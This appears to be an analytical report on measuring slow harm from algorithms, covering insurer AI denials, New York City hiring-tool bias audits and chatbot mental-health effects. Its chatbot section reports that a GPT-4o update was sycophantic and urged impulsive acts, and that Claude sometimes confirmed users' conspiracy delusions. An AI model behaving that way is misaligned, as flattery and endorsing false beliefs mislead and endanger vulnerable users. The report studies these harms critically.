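These figures don't measure how many denials involved an algorithm. In 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth over denials of care after a hospital stay, for example in a nursing facility. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). They also allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions, as the trade publication Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

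UnitedHealth denies this. A company spokesperson told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. The spokesperson said the company bases those decisions on CMS criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Records of the tool's predictions and the staff decisions that followed could help settle this disagreement. If staff nearly always ended coverage on the predicted date, it would be harder to describe the tool as only a guide. But staff might have chosen similar dates without it, so the comparison would also need decisions by people who had not seen the prediction.

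The plaintiffs waited more than two years for a court order for many of the relevant documents. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted all or part of their requests in six of seven categories. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for collecting evidence and for asking to represent a class of patients. In August, the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court had not ruled on whether the central allegations were true.

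### What insurers have had to publish since 2026

Since March 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers and several other kinds of health plan have had to publish yearly prior authorisation figures on their websites. CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting* lists the required figures, which include the percentages of requests approved and denied, the percentage of standard appeals that succeeded, and the average and median time to a decision. Insurers don't have to publish the number of requests or appeals, separate the figures by type of care, or show which decisions involved an algorithm.

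KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first results from large insurers, which cover 2025. The insurers denied 12% of standard prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The results don't include the share of denials that people appealed, so a supervisor cannot calculate even the wide range available for 2024.

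KFF calculated the average denial rates for 2024 and 2025 differently, so the rise from 7.7% to 12% may overstate the real increase. The 2024 average counts every request equally, while the 2025 average weights insurers by their number of members. This gives more weight to insurers such as UnitedHealth, which receives few requests per member but denies a large share of them. For example, suppose UnitedHealth and Elevance had equal membership and kept their 2024 rates (one request per member with 12.8% denied for UnitedHealth, three per member with 4.2% denied for Elevance). Their combined denial rate would be 6.4% if we counted requests equally but 8.5% if we weighted by members. Some of the rise may still be real, since UnitedHealth's own rate went from 12.8% to 17%, but the first figure covers all requests and the second only standard ones.

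In April, CMS (2026) proposed requiring insurers to publish counts as well as percentages, along with the number of denials they uphold on appeal. The proposal would make the figures much easier to interpret, but it would not require a separate count for algorithms.

The agency is also testing a more detailed data collection on individual decisions. CMS's *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (2025) covers the reason for a denial, the reviewer's qualifications and whether an outside vendor took part. It also includes the patient's Medicare number, which could let the agency link a denial to later hospital stays. CMS expected the first data from volunteer insurers in late 2026 and planned to include all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027.

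During the consultation, some people asked CMS to add a field showing whether AI had contributed to the decision. CMS replied that it would consider additional fields in future updates. The question about vendors is a poor substitute because a vendor may supply human reviewers, and an insurer may build its own software.

A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied through the use of technology such as AI. The usefulness of these counts would depend on how the bill defines such decisions. An insurer could leave out cases where a tool only guided its staff, arguing that the tool did not deny anything. A supervisor could avoid this argument by asking whether the reviewer had access to a model's output, whatever role the insurer says it played.

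### Records that make overrides informative

A supervisor could learn much more from an override log that recorded four things about every case, including those in which staff accepted the model's output:

| Field | What it helps to distinguish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the decision | A wrong prediction from a correct one that staff had good reason not to act on | Staff may invent a justification afterwards |
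| Time spent reviewing | Careful review from automatic approval | Easy cases are quick, and staff can leave a file open |
| Model version and displayed output | A change in the model from a change in staff behaviour | Neither reveals whether the data behind the output was correct |
| Later outcome | Good overrides from bad ones | The decision may itself have changed the outcome |

Insurers already publish how long they take to decide on a request, but this doesn't measure how long a reviewer spends on it. A request may wait in a queue for a day before a reviewer looks at it for ten seconds.

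The deployer should combine the log with blind re-review, giving a random sample of case files to second reviewers who see neither the model's output nor the first decision. In the invented offices, staff agreed with the model in 95% of cases. If the second reviewers were always right, they would agree with the model in 95% of office A's cases but only 80% of office B's. The 15-percentage-point gap in office B would show that staff were accepting recommendations they would not have reached themselves. A sample of 400 cases would measure the 80% to within about 4 percentage points.

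Reviewers make mistakes and disagree with one another, so two people should independently re-decide some of the cases without seeing the model's score. If they disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the original decisions, the disagreement alone is not evidence that staff defer to the model. Deference is more likely if the original decisions are consistently closer to the model's output than the blind decisions are. The deployer also has to remove notes that mention the score, but it can't fully undo the model's influence if a high score led the first worker to collect more information. In child protection, re-review should happen quickly because a reviewer may find a child who is still in danger.

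For Medicare Advantage, CMS could have independent clinicians re-decide a random sample of 1,000 denials that nobody appealed. If they would have approved 300, the error rate among unappealed denials (u) would be about 30%. The error rate for all denials in 2024 would then be about 36%, give or take 2.5 points, instead of anywhere between 9% and 98%. With 500 denials that involved an algorithm and 500 that did not, CMS would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points between their error rates, but insurers would first have to record which denials involved an algorithm.

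## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

The US Medicare agency, CMS, cannot yet tell which insurers' denials involved an algorithm. New York City has tried to avoid this problem in hiring by requiring employers to disclose when they use an automated tool and to publish how it treats different groups. The city council passed these requirements as Local Law 144 in 2021, and they took effect in July 2023. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), by the New York City Public Advocate, describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States.

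### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit has to test a tool for disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group than another, whether or not anyone intended them. A city rule sets out the details, and AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* is an unofficial copy of it. An employer that uses a covered tool to decide who advances in hiring or promotion must:

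- have an independent auditor test the tool every year
- publish a summary of the results on its website, including the number of applicants in each group
- tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool

The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

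The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that did best. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White | 500 | 175 | 35% | 0.88 |
| Black | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.63 |

Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women, but not by age or disability. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published the 0.63 ratio above would have complied with the law.

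### How a good ratio can hide harm

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. At nine of them, 30% of men and 30% of women advance. At the tenth, which uses different settings, 30% of men but 15% of women advance, a ratio of 0.5. In the combined data, 30% of men and 28.5% of women advance, so all ten employers can publish a ratio of 0.95.

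Data combined from several employers helps to find faults that affect every customer of a tool, because it includes more people from small groups. But it hides what happens at any one employer. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found that it was often unclear how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain results from the same analyses.

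The ratio also leaves out applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, and another 500 applicants did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such missing answers could move a group's selection rate:

lowest rate = advanced ÷ (applied + unknown)

highest rate = (advanced + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

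If all 500 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 270 ÷ 1,500, or 18%, and their ratio would be 0.6. If all 500 advanced instead, the women's rate would be 51%, well above the men's.

These extremes are unlikely, but a lot of data is missing. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. In the worst case, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants are divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

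When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can underestimate bias. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that carries out such audits. Suppose half of 500 men and half of 500 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, then 16% of men and 4% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

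Employers with too little real data can use test data instead, as 16% of the audit reports did. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for made-up applicants. With enough random scores, every group's ratio will be near 1, no matter how the tool treats real people.

### Low ratios without discrimination

Combining data can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each advances men and women at the same rate, but women apply mostly to the more selective one:

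| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Combined | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 0.43 |

Chance can also produce a low ratio in small groups. If a tool advances 30% of every group, a group of 20 applicants still has about a 24% chance of a ratio below 0.8 when compared with a large group at exactly 30%. An audit can contain up to 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations), so one low ratio is weak evidence. Auditors can leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report its size and selection rate.

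Groups of applicants may also differ in ways that matter for the job. If a job legally requires a licence held by 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another, a tool that checks only for the licence will produce a ratio of 0.67. A low ratio can therefore suggest discrimination but doesn't prove it.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rule defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and a manager's opinion and a written test 30% each, the law applies. If the employer then drops the test and gives the manager's opinion 60%, the law no longer applies, even though the score still counts for 40%. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers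 Aim to Close Loopholes* confirms that employers are outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

Each employer makes this judgement itself and does not have to report it to anyone. To see what an outsider could check, Wright and colleagues (2024, *Null Compliance*) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as if looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

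The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. They might not have used such a tool, or might have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. They might also have sent the notice by email, or hidden the audit so well that the students missed it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. In the terms used for crashes and drug injuries, the denominator is missing, so the 18 audits could have come from nearly all the employers that the law covered or from a small fraction.

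The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the 5% figure may not apply to shops or warehouses. But Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

Employers also have a reason to withhold a bad audit. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

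They suspect that this explains why only nine of the 386 ratios they collected were below 0.8. This low count is weaker evidence than the interviews, because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, about 40% of audits with 23 ratios would include at least one low ratio. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 53% of audits did. Some employers do publish unfavourable results, but nobody knows how many others keep them private.

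### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which carries out bias audits and may gain from stricter enforcement.

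One company can have several violations, so 17 violations among 32 companies is not a failure rate. The sample came from published lists of companies that had already posted audits, so neither review could reveal a company that should have posted an audit and didn't.

According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), the department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Someone on the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Better call handling would help only a little, because rejected applicants who received no notice have no reason to suspect a tool, just as doctors had no reason to suspect rofecoxib.

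In its response, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, closer checks of published audits and more use of the city's technical experts. However, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. A department that waits for complaints it seldom receives would find little evidence of non-compliance even if many employers were breaking the law.

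The department may now do more. It got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money and staff and is enforcing the law more aggressively in general. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The audit duties appear unchanged, since Cunningham and Witt describe the same duties in August 2026.

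### Are the audits reporting theatre?

The impact ratio can at least change when harm occurs. If an employer used its own complete data and its real cut-off score, a tool that rejected far more women than men would produce a low ratio. But the rules require none of this, and an employer with a bad result can withhold it without attracting attention. The ratio would also fail to detect a tool that rejects good applicants from every group equally.

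The audits are also slow to reveal changes. If an update halfway through the audited year lowered a group's ratio from 1 to 0.7, the full-year ratio would be about 0.85, still above the four-fifths line. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, so they could not have detected any change.

The law's biggest weakness is that nobody has to act on the results. An employer can keep using a tool whatever its ratio, and the department has no duty to investigate a low one. Other agencies enforce the laws against discrimination, but nobody has to send them the audits. The audits currently do almost nothing to help detect slow-developing harm.

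The law has still had some benefits. At least 11 firms have carried out audits under it, and the public can see figures that companies used to keep private. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data only because the law makes employers publish the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Some employers have stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), though this helps applicants only if the people who replaced the tools are less biased. Wright and colleagues, who criticize the law, think it has made employers measure their results and consider whether they need the tools at all.

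### Changes that would make the audits useful

The most important change is to stop letting employers decide whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. If the city also made every large employer declare each year whether it used such a system, it could check a random sample of those that answered no. The department wrote the narrow definition and the provisions on combined data and median scores in its own rule, so it could probably change them without a new law.

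Employers should then send their audits to the department, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions. Gerchick and colleagues found new audits posted over old ones at the same web address, which makes trends harder to see. They also want a standard format that includes the tool's version and the dates of the data. The law would also need to specify which step the audit covers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't settle whether an auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

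Each employer should report its own counts of applicants and selections, by type of job and at the cut-off it actually uses, including how many applicants whose group is unknown advanced. Quarterly counts would reveal a faulty update sooner than a yearly ratio. The department could still combine employers' counts to study small groups. Suppose 30% of applicants advance in the group with the highest selection rate, and another group makes up 2% of all applicants. An 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.8 between the two groups' selection rates would require about 330 people from the smaller group, or about 16,000 applicants in all. Few employers receive that many applicants for one type of job, but a popular tool's customers may together.

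Finally, the city should decide in advance what happens when a ratio is low, as the Basel rules do for trading models. A duty to investigate and to explain the result to the department within a set time would be fairer than an automatic ban, which would punish employers for chance results and encourage them to adjust the data. Employers would also be more willing to publish their audit results if honest testing counted in their favour. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, does not require bias audits, but it lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

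## General-purpose chatbots: emotional reliance, delusion and loss of independent judgement

An auditor of a hiring tool can count how many applicants advanced, but most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT don't end in a decision that anyone could count. If someone comes to depend on a chatbot for company, or slowly adopts a false belief that it keeps confirming, there may be no moment when something visibly goes wrong. Chatbot companies have the messages and users' ratings of the answers, but OpenAI found in April 2025 that those ratings can be misleading.

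### An update that users liked

OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, so staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

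The tests before launch had mostly looked good. OpenAI had tried the model on questions covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, then released it to a small number of users. Their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model all suggested they liked it.

The warnings came from staff who test each model by talking to it. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the model because users had responded well to it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

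User ratings probably helped cause the problem as well as hide it. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so a supervisor who received only satisfaction scores could have mistaken the flattery for an improvement.

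OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch if the model behaved badly, even if its metrics looked good. It also promised to take testers' impressions more seriously, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and announce even small updates. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, but neither account includes an estimate of how many of them the update harmed.

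OpenAI noticed within days because the change was abrupt. If a series of updates had each made the model slightly more flattering, each version would have seemed much like the one before. The remedy, as with a bank's yearly stability index, is to compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, a figure that the ethicist Irina Raicu attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

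| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding up the rows would double-count people who show more than one sign. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

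These estimates have a denominator, which most counts of AI incidents lack, but they don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so some of its users will inevitably mention it. To tell whether ChatGPT adds to the distress, a supervisor would need to know how common distress is among similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

A weekly percentage also doesn't show whether users are having a bad week or have a lasting problem. If the same 1.2 million people show signs of attachment every week, the total for a year is 1.2 million, and many of them may be in serious difficulty. If they are different people each week, the total is about 62 million, and most may have had a single emotional conversation. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by checking how many of the users flagged in one month are flagged again three months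 later.

OpenAI also estimated that, with its latest model, the rate of answers that fell short of its standards had dropped since August by 65% in real conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. The company did not publish the rates. A 65% drop could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad answers as the second.

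OpenAI did publish absolute results from tests, in which 91% of the new model's answers about suicide and self-harm met its standards, up from 77%. But it chose difficult cases for these tests, so the results don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as a good answer, reaching the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. For comparison, if half the answers were bad, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time.

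### False alarms at low rates

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results a great deal. The main reason is that a classifier, the software that flags worrying conversations, checks far more healthy users than ill ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users show genuine signs of psychosis, a rate of 0.1%. The classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

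| | Genuine cases flagged | Other users flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 999 | 0.19% |
| Genuine cases double | 1,800 | 998 | 0.28% |
| Genuine cases stay the same, but a new classifier wrongly flags 0.2% | 900 | 1,998 | 0.29% |

At the start, more than half of the flagged users are false alarms, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99.9% of healthy users as healthy. If the number of genuine cases then doubles, the reported rate rises by only 47%. A slight drop in the classifier's accuracy can raise the reported rate just as much, even if the number of genuine cases stays the same.

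A company that knows how often its classifier is wrong can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the first row, that is (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. But the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, the share of healthy users whom the classifier flags. If a company reports 0.15% and its classifier detects 90% of genuine cases, the true rate is 0.17% if the false-positive rate is zero, 0.06% if it is 0.1%, and zero if it is 0.15%. OpenAI's post gives neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate, and does not explain whether the company corrected its estimates.

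To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, clinicians would have to assess about 96,000 healthy users. It's much easier to have them assess a random sample of the users the classifier flagged. In the example, a sample of 400 would show that about 47% of the flags were correct, give or take five points. Multiplying 47% by the reported 0.19% gives 0.09%, which is close to the true rate and leaves out only the cases the classifier missed. If the company repeated this check every quarter, a supervisor could usually tell a rise in genuine cases from a rise in false alarms.

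OpenAI also warns that its future figures may not be comparable with these. The company could solve this by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a while, as a bank can when it replaces a risk model.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI does not appear to have updated its three estimates. A commentary in the health publication STAT still cited them in April 2026, according to Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026). In August, OpenAI reported that more than a billion people used ChatGPT, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). Applying the old percentages to the new total would be unwise because both the models and the users have changed.

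OpenAI can produce regular figures when it chooses to. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on a continuing series of aggregated data about how often people use ChatGPT and what they use it for.

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that average and adds that fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. A low average can hide a small group of very heavy users. If 98% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 2% spent four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes.

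OpenAI also reported that teenagers stopped or paused nearly half of conversations within five minutes of seeing a reminder to take a break. Many of those conversations might have ended then anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, the company would have to withhold it from a random sample of long conversations and compare those conversations with the rest.

On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards. When test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, alerts to parents often arrived late or not at all. OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some accounts for long enough and still received no timely alerts. The tests used little more than a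 dozen accounts, so they can reveal a possible fault but not how often it occurs.

An employee leaked an internal OpenAI document to the *New York Times*. It estimated that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other personal problems. The company's researchers warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions, according to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026).

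### When people let a chatbot decide

People can also lose some independent judgement without showing signs of illness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such loss in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic.

They call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might send officials a chatbot-written letter that misstates their view. Merely losing a skill doesn't count, so a driver who relies on satellite navigation is not disempowered.

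A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. For example, the potential to distort beliefs was mild if Claude failed to correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirmed a delusion.

To protect privacy, the team used a tool called Clio. One AI model removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest and wrote short descriptions of what had happened. Clio then grouped similar descriptions and produced a summary of each group, so the researchers could study common patterns without reading any particular person's conversation. Anthropic gives the following approximate rates:

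| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would be about 76,000 conversations a day. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' claims that the authorities or their families were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote messages to users' partners, which the users appeared to send word for word. Users mostly asked for this kind of help and seldom questioned what they received.

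The team also found signs that some of the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message they then regretted. Sharma and colleagues think these are probably underestimates, because many people never return to tell a chatbot what happened. But at rates this low, false alarms could also have pushed the figures up.

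The published checks can't show how accurate the rates of severe cases are. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human chose "severe". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Supervisors should also ask for rates by topic, because the overall rate can change when people start using a chatbot for different things. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Suppose conversations about relationships make up 5% of the total and have a rate of 8%, while all others have a rate of 0.5%. The overall rate is then 0.88%. If coding grows and the share about relationships falls to 2.5%, the overall rate drops to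 0.69%, even though Claude treats people who ask about relationships exactly as before.

### A rising trend, and ratings that can't warn of it

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for too short a time to study trends, so the team instead analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which the company keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase.

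The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months. Sharma and colleagues can't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed. Better models could even have produced the rise by making fewer mistakes. For example, if 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 50 are complaints about simple mistakes, halving the mistakes would leave 75 rated conversations and raise the worrying share from 5% to 6.7%.

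A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by rating a random sample of all conversations every month and keeping only the totals. It would then have a long record of the trend without storing anyone's messages for years.

Users gave the worrying conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when people appeared to have acted against their values or judgement, often with regret, but above average when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. User ratings are therefore a particularly poor way to detect delusion, because someone convinced by a false belief has no reason to complain.

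### A four-week trial

Supervisors can't tell from transcripts whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, but an experiment can test some possible causes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the eleven researchers worked for OpenAI and the rest for MIT.

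The team randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. That made nine groups. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but also spent slightly less time with others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as holidays or the time of year.

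The differences between the groups were small. For the same amount of use, people whose chatbot had a neutral voice scored 0.04 points lower on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale than people who used text, or about a twentieth of the standard deviation of participants' scores at the start. The benefits of voice disappeared among people who used it for longer each day. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

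Heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the team did not assign people to heavy or light use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of use, including none.

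The trial was also too small and too short to provide much evidence about psychosis. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, fewer than one of the 981 participants would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The average participant was about 40 and used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, so the results may not apply to a teenager who talks to it for hours.

### Finding out what happened to the person

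If a user describes suicidal thoughts and then never comes back, the company doesn't know whether they recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. A user who seems deluded may be writing a novel. Even a person who announces that they have left their partner may have made a good decision. A supervisor who wants to count harm needs information from outside the conversation, and there are several ways to get it:

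| Source | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | Hospital admissions for psychosis or self-harm, and deaths | Misses people who never seek treatment |
| Repeated surveys of users | Loneliness, sleep, relationships and reliance | The people worst affected may not answer |
| A follow-up panel that includes non-users | Changes before and after people start or stop using chatbots | Too small to detect rare harms |

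Linked health records made it possible to study rofecoxib, but with chatbots it would be harder to separate cause from effect. A person who is becoming manic may sleep less and chat all night, so heavy use shortly before a hospital admission could be an early symptom of the mania rather than a result of the chatbot use. Comparing each patient with their own past worked fairly well for rofecoxib but would not solve this problem.

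Chatbot companies are unusually well placed to detect slow-developing harm because they already give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users. Suppose one in 1,000 users is hospitalised for a mental-health crisis each year. Detecting a 20% higher rate in one of two equal groups would take about 660,000 person-years in total. Eight million people, or 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025, would accumulate that in a month.

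Few users would live where a researcher could link their records, and slow harm may take longer than a month to appear. If a tenth of users agreed to have their records linked and had usable records, the study would take ten months. But the company would have to keep the two groups on different versions throughout, and it couldn't justify that once it suspected that one version was dangerous.

A panel is better for common problems such as loneliness. Among 10,000 weekly users, only about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but all 10,000 could answer questions about how lonely they feel. A panel could also follow people who switch between chatbots, which no single company can do.

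### The cost to privacy

People tell chatbots things they may not tell their doctors or families. A file linking those conversations to hospital records would be extremely sensitive, and thieves, employers or courts might want it. Fear of monitoring could also stop people from asking for help. In the classifier example, more than half of the users in a file of suspected psychosis cases would have shown no genuine signs of it.

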